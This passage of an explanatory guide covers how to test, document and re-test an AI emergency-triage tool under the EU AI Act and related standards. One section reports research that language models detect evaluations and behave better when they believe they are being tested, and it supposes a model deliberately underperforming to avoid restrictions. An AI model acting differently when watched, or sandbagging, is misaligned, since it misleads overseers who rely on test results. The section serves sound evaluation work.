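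It is unclear whether a silent trial needs this consent. The Act's definition, in AGORA's copy, covers temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose in real-world conditions", which seems to include silent trials. A provider could argue that a hidden flag serves no purpose in anyone's care. In Boston, the ethics board waived consent for the silent trial because the risk to patients was minimal. Article 60 contains no such exception, so a European provider would be wise to ask the authority first. A hospital that silently tests a product already on the market is probably outside Article 60, which covers tests before launch.

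The European Union's 2026 amendment added a separate rule for vehicles, aircraft and machinery, Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests of AI in these products. A state that permits them must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan and notify the Commission before using the framework. The framework must include most of the safeguards in Article 60, but not the one about reversing the system's outputs, presumably because physical actions such as braking can't be undone.

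### A/B tests and previews

Software companies often test new versions on their customers. In an A/B test, the company randomly sends some users to the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. In a private preview, selected customers try a product before its release. Developers of language models also put unreleased models on public websites where visitors compare answers.

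CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the legal status of these practices is unsettled. CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An A/B test inside a high-risk product already on sale could therefore count as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. If it counts as a release, the provider might need a new conformity assessment before any user sees the change.

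General-purpose models and systems that are not high-risk have no equivalent of Article 60, so how authorities interpret the exemption matters a great deal for them. CERRE warns that a strict interpretation would burden companies that update their products often, while a loose one would weaken the Act. It adds that a provider can avoid Article 60 by classifying its system as not high-risk, though an authority may later disagree.

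The triage provider can avoid most of the uncertainty about A/B tests by running the new version silently alongside the old one. Both versions score the same patients, and nobody's place in the queue depends on chance. The provider needs an A/B test only for changes that affect how nurses behave, such as a new design for the warning on their screen.

### Should every hospital run its own test?

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that passing tests at one or a few other hospitals gives false reassurance, because a model that works at a second hospital may still fail at a third. They say each hospital should instead test the model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly, since its performance can decline over time.

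The sepsis studies support the first half of this argument. Nobody could have predicted from Emory's results that Michigan needed a cut-off of 14. Wong and colleagues also recommend that every health system validate the model locally.

The main objection to local testing is cost. A small hospital with 30 arrivals a day, one or two of them urgent, would need about six months to collect records of 278 urgent patients. If two doctors each spent five minutes on each of the 5,560 records, labelling would take more than 900 hours of doctors' time, which the hospital would have to pay for again whenever it repeated the test. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these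 checks, so a rule that relies on local testing could protect patients least at the poorest hospitals.

A small hospital can at least check whether sensitivity has fallen sharply. It would see 60 urgent patients in about 40 days, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6.5 points around a sensitivity of 93%. That sample is too small to prove that the tool meets a 90% threshold, but it would very probably be enough to detect a fall to 70%. Labelling would take about 200 hours. Several small hospitals with the same reception software could also pool their records, or the provider could supply the testing software and pay for the labels.

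Dropping external validation would still be a mistake. If a model performs poorly everywhere, one good study at several hospitals can establish this before hundreds of others buy it. With local testing alone, each hospital would have to discover the fault itself. It would be sensible for the provider to show that the tool works at a range of hospitals, and for each hospital to check that it works there too.

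### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A simple model that turns a patient's age and complaint into a score does, but a large language model may not, because it can detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an unusually tidy patient record or a question in the style of a well-known benchmark.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test conversations from real ones, using 1,000 conversations from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have since become much more capable. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's safety tests, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted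 by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to deceive its users or secretly break rules. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also more often included statements that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to suggest that the situation was real, misbehaviour became more common. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model's awareness of the test.

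Suppose the language model in the triage tool invents a symptom in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 4% of all others. If it correctly classifies 80% of the test cases, the provider will measure an error rate of 1.6%. If it misclassifies only 5% of real cases as tests, the error rate in use will be about 3.9%, and a larger test would not correct the provider's underestimate.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, the results are probably least reliable for honesty, obedience to rules and other conduct that the model can vary. Knowing that a case is a test does not help the model judge whether a patient's stomach pain is urgent, although it might make the model work more carefully. A model could also do worse on purpose, for instance if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

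Testers can make the cases more realistic by using real records with their spelling mistakes left in, and by sending them through the same software at the same pace as ordinary arrivals. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour with and without them, but a model may detect a test without any sign of it in the written reasoning. A silent trial offers better protection because the model receives real patients' data just as it would in use. The provider must still ensure that the model's instructions don't reveal that the outputs will stay hidden.

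## How should tests and their results be recorded?

A hospital that buys the triage tool and an authority that investigates a death two years later both depend on the written record, because neither was present when the provider tested the tool. Recording only "93% sensitivity" is not enough, because it leaves out which version was tested, which patients the provider excluded and which other tests the tool failed.

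### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Point 2(g) of the annex, in AGORA's copy of the 2024 text, covers testing. The provider must describe its testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also include the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other parts of the annex require the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the accuracy for specific groups, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system.

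The word "all" suggests that the file should also include reports of failed tests. However, the Act does not specify when an informal trial run becomes a test that needs a report, so a provider could try the tool five times and write up only the last attempt. A log of every use of the test set would show the earlier attempts.

Small and medium-sized companies may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized.

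Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after launch. The list of what to keep does not include the test data, so an authority reading a report in year eight could be unable to rerun the test. Keeping patients' records that long may also conflict with data protection law. The provider should at least note where the records are and their deletion date.

The provider and the hospital must both keep the logs that the tool generates in use for at least six months, a much shorter minimum than for the test reports. If a family complains after a year, the test reports will still exist, but the record of what the tool showed the nurse that night may be gone. A hospital would be wise to keep these logs longer where the law allows.

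Deployers receive much less than the full file. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the accuracy figures and any known circumstances that could change them. They need to include results for particular groups and information about the test data only "when appropriate". For the triage tool, results for infants are clearly appropriate. The hospital has no right under this article to the logs or the reports of failed tests, but it can ask for them in the contract.

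### Five documents

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), part 3 of the general series on software testing, supplies templates for test documents. ISO/IEC's specification on testing AI confirms that the documentation for any AI system can meet the templates' requirements. Five of them cover most of what Annex IV asks about testing:

| Document | Contents | Use under Annex IV |
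|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Objectives, methods and schedule | Testing procedures and metrics |
| Test case specification | Inputs and the result expected for each | Characteristics of the test data |
| Test execution log | Time, description and impact of each event during testing | Test logs |
| Test incident report | An event that needs investigation, its severity and its status | Evidence of limitations and risks |
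| Test completion report | Work done, departures from the plan, measurements and remaining risks | Signed and dated report |

A test incident can be as minor as a crash during a trial run. It is not the same as a "serious incident" in the AI Act, which involves harm such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights.

The templates need some adapting for a system that passes or fails on its error rates. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a test result as the pass or failure of one specific test case. By that definition, the triage tool failed 1,935 cases in the test on 10,000 arrivals (35 missed patients and 1,900 false flags), although it may have passed overall. A separate incident report for each failure would be impractical, so it makes more sense to store the outcome of every case in a file and write an incident report for each pattern in the errors, such as a high miss rate among infants.

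The documents need not be elaborate. The standard allows spreadsheets and even photographs of a whiteboard, though a provider that has to produce its file after ten years should probably use a more durable format.

### What another team needs

A good way to check a record is to give it to people who took no part in the test and ask them to repeat it. If the model is fixed and the data are the same, they should get exactly 465 correct flags. If they get 461, something is missing from the record. They need:

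- the exact version of the model, of the code that prepares the inputs and calculates the scores, and of the software that both rely on
- the list of test cases and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file
- the cut-off, and the data on which the developers chose it
- the instructions given to the people who labelled the cases, and how often they disagreed
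- the number of cases excluded, and the reason for each exclusion
- crashes and missing outputs, and how the testers counted them
- each departure from the plan, and whether the testers had already seen any results when they made it

CEN's October 2025 draft on quality management requires the provider to be able to link each version of a system to all its documentation and written evidence. It also recommends linking each version to its particular models and datasets.

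Exclusions deserve the most suspicion because they can look like routine data cleaning. Suppose the provider drew 10,212 arrivals and left out 212 who went home before anyone established how urgent they were. If 30 of these were urgent and the tool flagged only 10 of them, its sensitivity would be 475 out of 530, or 89.6% instead of 93%. The provider cannot know the true numbers, but if the record shows the exclusion, a reader can work out how much it might matter.

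For a language model, the record should also include the full prompt, with any hidden instructions and examples, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs. It should list any documents or tools that the model could consult, the number of runs per case and the rule for combining them. If another model graded the answers, the record should include that model's version and prompt, its error rates against human graders, and both the raw and corrected scores.

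A test may not be repeatable even with a complete record, because a supplier can withdraw a model or change it without changing its name. The provider should therefore save every output. Another team could then grade the saved outputs again, even if it could no longer generate new ones.

### A sample record

The completion report for the triage tool might begin like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
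| Report | TR-31, 9 October 2026, signed by the head of testing and an emergency doctor |
| System | Triage tool 2.1, cut-off 5%, chosen on the tuning set |
| Plan | TP-12, approved 1 September 2026, before anyone ran the tool on the test set |
| Data | Random sample of 10,212 arrivals in 2025 at 90 hospitals that supplied no training or tuning data; checksum in the log |
| Reference standard | Two doctors who could not see the flags, and a third to settle disagreements |
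| Exclusions | 212 patients who left before anyone established how urgent they were |
| Incident | Server ran out of memory after 6,214 records; testers restarted from the first record without looking at any scores |
| Departure from the plan | One doctor instead of two labelled 140 records, because a reviewer was ill |
| Decision | No release for children under two |

The results follow, each next to the threshold from the plan:

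| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 465 of 500 (93%) | 90.8–95.2% | Whole interval above 90% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, aged two and over | 437 of 460 (95%) | 93.0–97.0% | Whole interval above 90% | Pass |
| Sensitivity, under two | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | Result of at least 85% | Fail |
| Specificity, all patients | 7,600 of 9,500 (80%) | 79.2–80.8% | Whole interval above 75% | Pass |
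| Flag changes when testers reword the complaint | 60 of 2,000 pairs (3%) | 2.3–3.7% | Whole interval below 5% | Pass |

A separate incident report would cover the failed test. It might explain that nine of the 12 missed infants came from hospitals that record infants' ages in months, which the tool reads as years. The developers could then fix this error, but once they have studied these 40 infants, they need different ones for the next acceptance test.

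The decision also changes which figures the provider should advertise. If the tool is no longer meant for infants, the 93% does not describe the patients it will serve. The instructions for use should give the 95% for patients aged two and over, the specificity recalculated for that group, and a clear statement that the tool failed its test on infants.

### Formats for publication

The technical file is confidential, so developers and researchers use other formats to tell the public about their tests. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a short format, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It describes a model's intended use, training and evaluation data, known limits, and results for different groups and combinations of groups. The format suits almost any model, but the developer decides how much to put under each heading, and a card can look complete even if it omits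 the number of test cases.

Medical researchers have stricter checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate a model that predicts a patient's condition or future health. The items include the sample size and the reasons for it, the handling of missing data, and how others can obtain the model, code and data. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and focuses on the comparison with a reference standard. Researchers who follow it account for the patients who dropped out, so they would have to report the 212 exclusions. They also report how they collected and divided the data, and whether they looked for bias.

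A paper on the triage tool's probabilities should follow TRIPOD+AI. STARD-AI is a better guide for reporting the tool's yes-or-no flags, even though the tool makes no diagnosis. Both checklists help readers judge a study, but following them doesn't make the study good, because researchers could report every item faithfully and still have tested the tool on the wrong patients.

### What makers of medical AI disclose

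When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Of these summaries, 53.3% gave no sample size, 81.6% did not give the number of sites, and 95.5% left out the demographic characteristics of the people tested. The makers had put no test data online for 88.6% of the devices.

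Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. Even if half of them had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 93% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and results for small subgroups would be almost useless.

Disclosure has improved in some respects. Among devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 28.4% had test data online, compared with 1.6% of earlier devices. The share with an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share that reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

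*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 29.2% of the devices' summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, 43.5% gave the sex of the people tested and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. Some of these omissions may be justified. For example, sensitivity is not a natural measure for software that sharpens images.

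Both studies counted only what is public, and FDA reviewers may have seen much more. But a hospital choosing between two products cannot compare sensitivities that the makers have not published. Evidence of benefit to patients is even scarcer. The main finding of a census of devices cleared up to 5 December 2025 is also its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

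A similar count for high-risk systems in Europe should become possible once the duties apply. Under Annex VIII of the original Act, providers must submit their instructions for use when they register a system in an EU database, and most of the database will be public. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do not have to submit these instructions.

### Publishing or withholding the test cases

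Publishing the triage test set would let outside doctors look for wrong labels and let statisticians recalculate every result. It would also expose patients' records, and developers could train models on the answers, making the set useless for testing. Open access to the programming benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed helped engineers find faulty problems but also let models learn some of the solutions.

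The provider can publish part of the material. It might release 50 of the 2,000 reworded complaints as examples, and the rest when it replaces the set. It could also publish a table with one row per patient that contains only the age group, the label and the flag. Anyone could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the labels are correct. The provider would have to merge age groups with very few patients, since a neighbour might recognise the only 102-year-old who arrived that year.

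Publishing the checksum of a secret test set before the test takes almost no effort. If the provider later shows the set to an auditor, the auditor can use the checksum to confirm that nobody has removed inconvenient cases since it was published.

The most thorough compromise is full disclosure to an auditor, which the AI Act already provides for where a notified body assesses a system. Under Annex VII, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs this. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only when other ways of verifying compliance have failed. The triage provider assesses its own tool, so an auditor would be involved only if the provider invited one. A hospital could make this a condition of buying the tool.

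An auditor can check a sample of the 10,000 records, but the choice of sample matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that doctors had wrongly labelled 95 non-urgent patients as urgent. A random sample of 100 from all the records would contain about one of these errors on average, and nearly 40% of such samples would contain none. A random sample of 30 from the 595 records labelled urgent would contain about five.

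## Which changes to a deployed system call for a new test?

The sample report describes version 2.1 of the triage tool, which the provider released only for patients aged two and over. Suppose within a year the provider corrects the error with infants' ages, retrains the model on newer records and moves the flag to another part of the nurse's screen. After each change, the provider has to work out how much of the report still applies.

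The provider also has to decide, separately, whether the law requires a new conformity assessment. A test is prudent whenever a change could alter an earlier result, and one line of code can do that. If a programmer fixes the infants' ages but accidentally divides every patient's age by twelve, the tool will treat an 84-year-old as a seven-year-old. Rerunning the old tests would probably reveal the mistake within minutes, without involving a regulator. By contrast, if the provider started advertising the tool for infants, that might well require a new assessment even with no change to the code, because advertising counts towards the intended purpose.

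| Change to the triage tool | Prudent test | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag moves to another part of the screen | Short trial with nurses | Unlikely |
| Security patch | Repeat of the system tests | Unlikely if the results stay the same |
| Retraining on last year's arrivals | Accuracy test, overall and by group | Depends on the results and on what the first assessment covered |
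| Extension to children under two | Accuracy test on new infants | Probably, unless the provider planned it in the first assessment |

### Substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), in AGORA's copy of the 2024 text, defines this as a change that meets all of these conditions:

- It takes place after the system has gone on the market or into service.
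- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Whether a change calls for a new test does not depend on how much code it alters. A new cut-off takes seconds to enter, but it could call for a new test if it makes the tool miss too many patients.

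The word "affects" is difficult because it can be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose retraining raises the triage tool's sensitivity from 93% to 95%. On a broad reading, this affects compliance because the tool now meets the accuracy requirement to a different degree, so almost every retraining would count. On a narrower reading, a change counts only if the system might no longer meet a requirement. *Recital 128*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider often cannot tell whether a change has such an effect without running some tests, so the legal decision depends on the engineers' results.

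The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, supports the narrower reading. CERRE, the think tank that examined the status of A/B tests, sets out its three criteria for a modification that turns an old product into a new one:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
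- Somebody makes the product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

An update that only improves the triage tool would not meet the risk criterion, so it would not be a substantial modification. Recital 128 describes the Act's concept as in line with the established one for products, which gives the provider a good argument for reading "affects" the same way. A court could still prefer the literal wording of Article 3(23).

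According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the current deployer continues to use it. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool for its own patients therefore cannot avoid this assessment by arguing that it isn't selling anything.

When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This reduces the work if the provider adds a new screen, but much less if it retrains the model, because retraining can change every patient's score. The provider would then need to repeat nearly all the accuracy tests.

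### Changes that the provider foresaw

The exemption for foreseen changes matters a lot to companies that update their software every few weeks. Article 43(4) applies it specifically to systems that continue to learn after launch. The provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them.

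In the recital, "learning" means that a system automatically adapts how it works. This would cover a triage tool that adjusts its own cut-off every night, but probably not one that engineers retrain every spring, so the second tool's provider has to rely on the more general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). These words are vague. A provider that writes "We will retrain the model from time to time" has foreseen retraining, but nobody could have assessed the effects from that sentence. The provider would have a stronger case if it had specified the kind of data, the tests and the worst acceptable results, much as American device makers do in a predetermined change control plan.

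CERRE points out that this gives providers a choice. A broader first assessment costs more at the start, but it leaves room for later changes and so makes a new assessment less likely.

### Who has to reassess the system

The duty to retest falls on whoever makes the change. *Article 25*, published by activeMind.legal, makes a deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if they substantially modify it and it remains high-risk. A hospital whose IT department retrains the triage tool on local patient data could therefore take on the provider's duties, including testing. CERRE found nothing in the Act that directly requires the hospital to tell the original provider about the change. If a doctor later complained about missed strokes, the original provider might spend weeks examining a version that the hospital no longer uses.

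The triage tool's provider assesses its own system, so it decides both whether a change is substantial and whether the modified tool passes. An authority may later disagree, so each time the provider concludes that a change is not substantial, it should record its reasons and the test results that support them.

The decision can also bring an old system under the Act. Systems launched before the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An exempt triage tool would therefore probably come under the Act if the provider extended it to infants.

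### The missing guidelines

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* gives no deadline for them. Guidelines on the overlap with product law are due by 1 August 2027. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and no public draft appeared to exist by early December.

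On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the same term in another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for digital products (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance is non-binding and contains flowcharts and 67 practical examples on this and other topics. According to CERRE, in an earlier draft the criterion for a software update was whether it introduced new or increased risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. Relevant factors included new routes of attack and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks.

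The triage provider could use this method, but would have to apply it to more than cybersecurity. The factors would identify an update that accepts complaints from patients' own phones, because it gives attackers a new way in. They might not identify a retrained model that misses more elderly patients, because it may be no easier to attack than the old one.

### Four layers of change

CERRE proposes a list of technical and organisational changes for the Commission's guidelines, divided into four layers. The companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, such as Apple and Microsoft, would benefit if fewer updates counted as substantial, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The list is useful in any case as a way to make sure that nobody overlooks a change:

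| Layer | CERRE's examples | Example for the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on different data, a new architecture, a new type of input | Engineers retrain the model on records from rural hospitals |
| Surrounding system | New tools or data sources, a revised system prompt | The tool starts to read patients' earlier diagnoses |
| Safeguards | Changes to filters, guardrails or safety thresholds | The tool no longer warns staff when a patient's age is missing |
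| Organisation | Changes to human oversight or to responsibility for monitoring | One nurse watches the waiting room at night instead of two |

Changes to the organisation are the easiest to miss because they don't alter the software. In the staged trial described earlier, the nurses and the tool together caught 84% of urgent patients, partly because the nurses noticed 20 of the 35 whom the tool had missed. If a single nurse working with the tool noticed only 8 of those 35, the figure would fall to about 82%, even if that nurse acted on as many of the tool's correct flags.

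A new staff rota may not count as "a change to an AI system" in the legal sense. CERRE includes human oversight in its list because oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, but a hospital could reply that it changed only its staffing, not the system. The case for a new test is much stronger than that for a new conformity assessment, because the old trial with nurses no longer reflects how the department works.

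### A hiring tool

CERRE gives the example of a fictional retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. CERRE considers these changes likely to count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover them. The retailer would then become the provider.

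CERRE also describes four variants with only one change each, and finds all of them harder to classify.

In one, the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, from accountants to lorry drivers. CERRE finds the law unclear when a purpose expands within a single listed use, such as recruitment. The stronger argument seems to be that this change is substantial, because the definition depends on the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, which was entry-level shop work. A tool that gives weight to weekend availability may rank accountants badly. The retailer could reply that it hasn't changed the tool, only used it outside its instructions, but that would break the separate rule that deployers must follow the instructions for use.

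In another variant, the department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This looks like maintenance, and CERRE recommends that routine changes generally remain outside the regime, but it also warns that performance may shift between demographic groups. Suppose the old model shortlisted 80% of 500 qualified younger applicants and 80% of 100 qualified older ones. The new model shortlists 84% of the younger group and 60% of the older one. Both models shortlist 480 of the 600, so the overall figure does not show the serious loss for older applicants. Whether retraining counts as substantial should depend on the results for each group, as well as on what the first assessment allowed.

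The department could also lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a control that the vendor supplied. The vendor must have expected customers to use the control, which favours the exemption, but it may not have assessed every setting. If recruiters have 1,000 minutes to read applications, lengthening the shortlist from 100 people to 400 cuts the time for each from ten minutes to two and a half, and the recruiters may start to accept the tool's ranking without checking it. Human oversight is then weaker, even though no code or training data has changed. A vendor can avoid much of the dispute by testing a range of settings before launch and limiting the control to that range.

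In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE says the outcome depends on whether the vendor anticipated such an update or can use the exemption for systems that continue to learn. That exemption seems a poor fit, because the vendor is installing a different model, not letting the system adapt automatically. Without a detailed plan in the first assessment, this change is the most likely of the variants to count as substantial. The tool needs a full accuracy test either way, because good results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

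The effects of small updates can also add up. Suppose the triage provider accepts any update that lowers measured sensitivity by no more than one percentage point. Five updates that each lower it by 0.6 points would all pass, but together they would reduce sensitivity from 93% to 90%. CERRE suggests that authorities could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra burden. A simpler safeguard is for the provider to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

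### When one update upsets other systems

An update can also make a system worse that nobody has touched. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B recommends doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients' vital signs after the operation. It raises the alarm sooner for patients in A's high-risk class.
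- System D helps staff allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on more recent patients, and its predictions for elderly people become more accurate. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A now means something different, and B and C were validated with the old scores.

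Suppose the new version of A moves 1,500 of 10,000 elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, and about 8% of those moved, or 120, deteriorate after their operation. C would have caught 108 of the 120 (90%) with the stricter alarm settings for high-risk patients, but it catches only 90 (75%) with the looser settings for low-risk patients. The improvement to A has therefore caused C to miss 18 more deteriorating patients, although C's software has not changed. System D may then send some of the 18 home too early.

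Each vendor's test reports could be complete and accurate, because the fault arises only when the systems work together. CERRE considers it unclear where the substantial modification lies in such a case and who is responsible for it. The Act gives A's vendor some reason to consider the other systems, because its definition of foreseeable misuse, in AGORA's copy, includes use that results from interaction with "other systems, including other AI systems". But the vendor may not know which products a hospital has connected to A.

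The hospital is the only party that can see the whole chain. It could keep a list of which system uses which outputs and contractually require vendors to announce updates before installing them. When A changes, the hospital would then know to test B and C with the new scores, and then D if C's estimates change. The same applies if a hospital feeds the triage tool's flags into software that assigns beds.

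### Medical devices

Medical device regulators have had to classify software changes for years. CERRE recommends that the AI Act's guidelines draw on MDCG 2020-3, a document by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group. It contains a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant changes. A changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature can count as significant, while a security update generally does not.

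However, the document was written for a narrow purpose. Devices certified under the EU's older directives may stay on the market for a transitional period, but a significant change in their design or intended purpose ends this permission, and the maker must then certify the device under the newer Medical Device Regulation. A threshold designed for this purpose may be too strict or too loose for deciding when an AI system needs a new assessment.

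The FDA's test puts more weight on possible harm. The maker of a moderate-risk device must obtain a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 breaks this down for software. A change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, or to return a device to its cleared specification, usually needs only a written record. For other changes, the maker considers whether they:

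- create or alter a risk of significant harm
- require a new or different safeguard against such harm
- could significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance.

The maker decides before release which changes will call for a new test, then checks that decision with its routine tests. If the routine tests give unexpected results, the maker has to reconsider.

Suppose the triage tool has gained a diagnostic function and become a medical device, and the provider replaces its algorithm with a faster one that should give the same answers. Under MDCG 2020-3, the new algorithm is itself a sign of a significant change. Under the FDA's guidance, the provider might need only a written record if it can show that the risks and clinical performance stay the same. The European approach is easier to apply because anyone can see whether the algorithm has changed, but the FDA's is better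 at separating harmless changes from dangerous ones, though only if the provider estimates the risk honestly.

### General-purpose models

The idea of a substantial modification works less well for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot built on a large language model. CERRE explains that these systems usually have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is nothing to compare a later version with.

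A new use can still bring such a system under the high-risk rules, for instance when a company uses a licensed chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants. The rules are less clear when HR staff rank applicants themselves but use the company's general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE gives a similar example of university teachers who mark exams by hand against sample solutions that a chatbot wrote. An AI agent, which can plan and use other software, might start comparing candidates as part of a larger task. Article 25 is hard to apply to the agent's case because nobody deliberately chose the new purpose.

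*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes another threshold, for companies that modify the model itself. Under Commission guidelines, a company is presumed to become the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵. The Commission expects few companies to reach it.

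Computing power is only a rough guide to risk. A developer might weaken a model's refusals to give dangerous advice with a small amount of further training, far below the threshold. Endal and colleagues, compliance professionals including one who co-owns or works for a firm that sells compliance services, note that the threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm).

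This threshold determines who has a provider's duties. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out when developers should re-evaluate models with systemic risk. A developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons can include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the developer must update the report before release. Developers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed to the Code, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

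The companies' own early policies had numerical triggers based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods:

| Policy | Increase in effective compute that called for a new evaluation | Trigger based on later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | None with a fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of progress |
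| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated improvements |

A model with five times the effective compute of the last one tested would have met OpenAI's and Anthropic's triggers, but not Google DeepMind's. The differences suggest that nobody had strong evidence for a particular number. All three companies have since revised their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, also covered significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Such triggers can catch a model that becomes more dangerous without much extra training, but they leave the company to judge what is "significant".

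These evaluations cannot replace the triage provider's own tests. They mostly test for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a new model could pass them all while handling misspelt complaints worse than the old one. The provider should have its supplier announce model changes in advance and keep the old version available until the tool has passed its tests with the new one.

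## Which changes in the world call for a new test, and how are they noticed?

The triage tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. When the population around a hospital ages, a new virus spreads or the reception desk gets different software, last year's test becomes a less reliable measure of how well the tool works for current patients. Such events can cause drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Most of these changes are unannounced, so the provider and the hospital need ways to notice them.

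### Three kinds of drift

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, sort the possible causes of a fall in performance by what has changed:

| What changes | Example for the triage tool | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A retirement village opens nearby, and the share of patients over 80 doubles | Sensitivity falls if the tool is worse at judging older patients |
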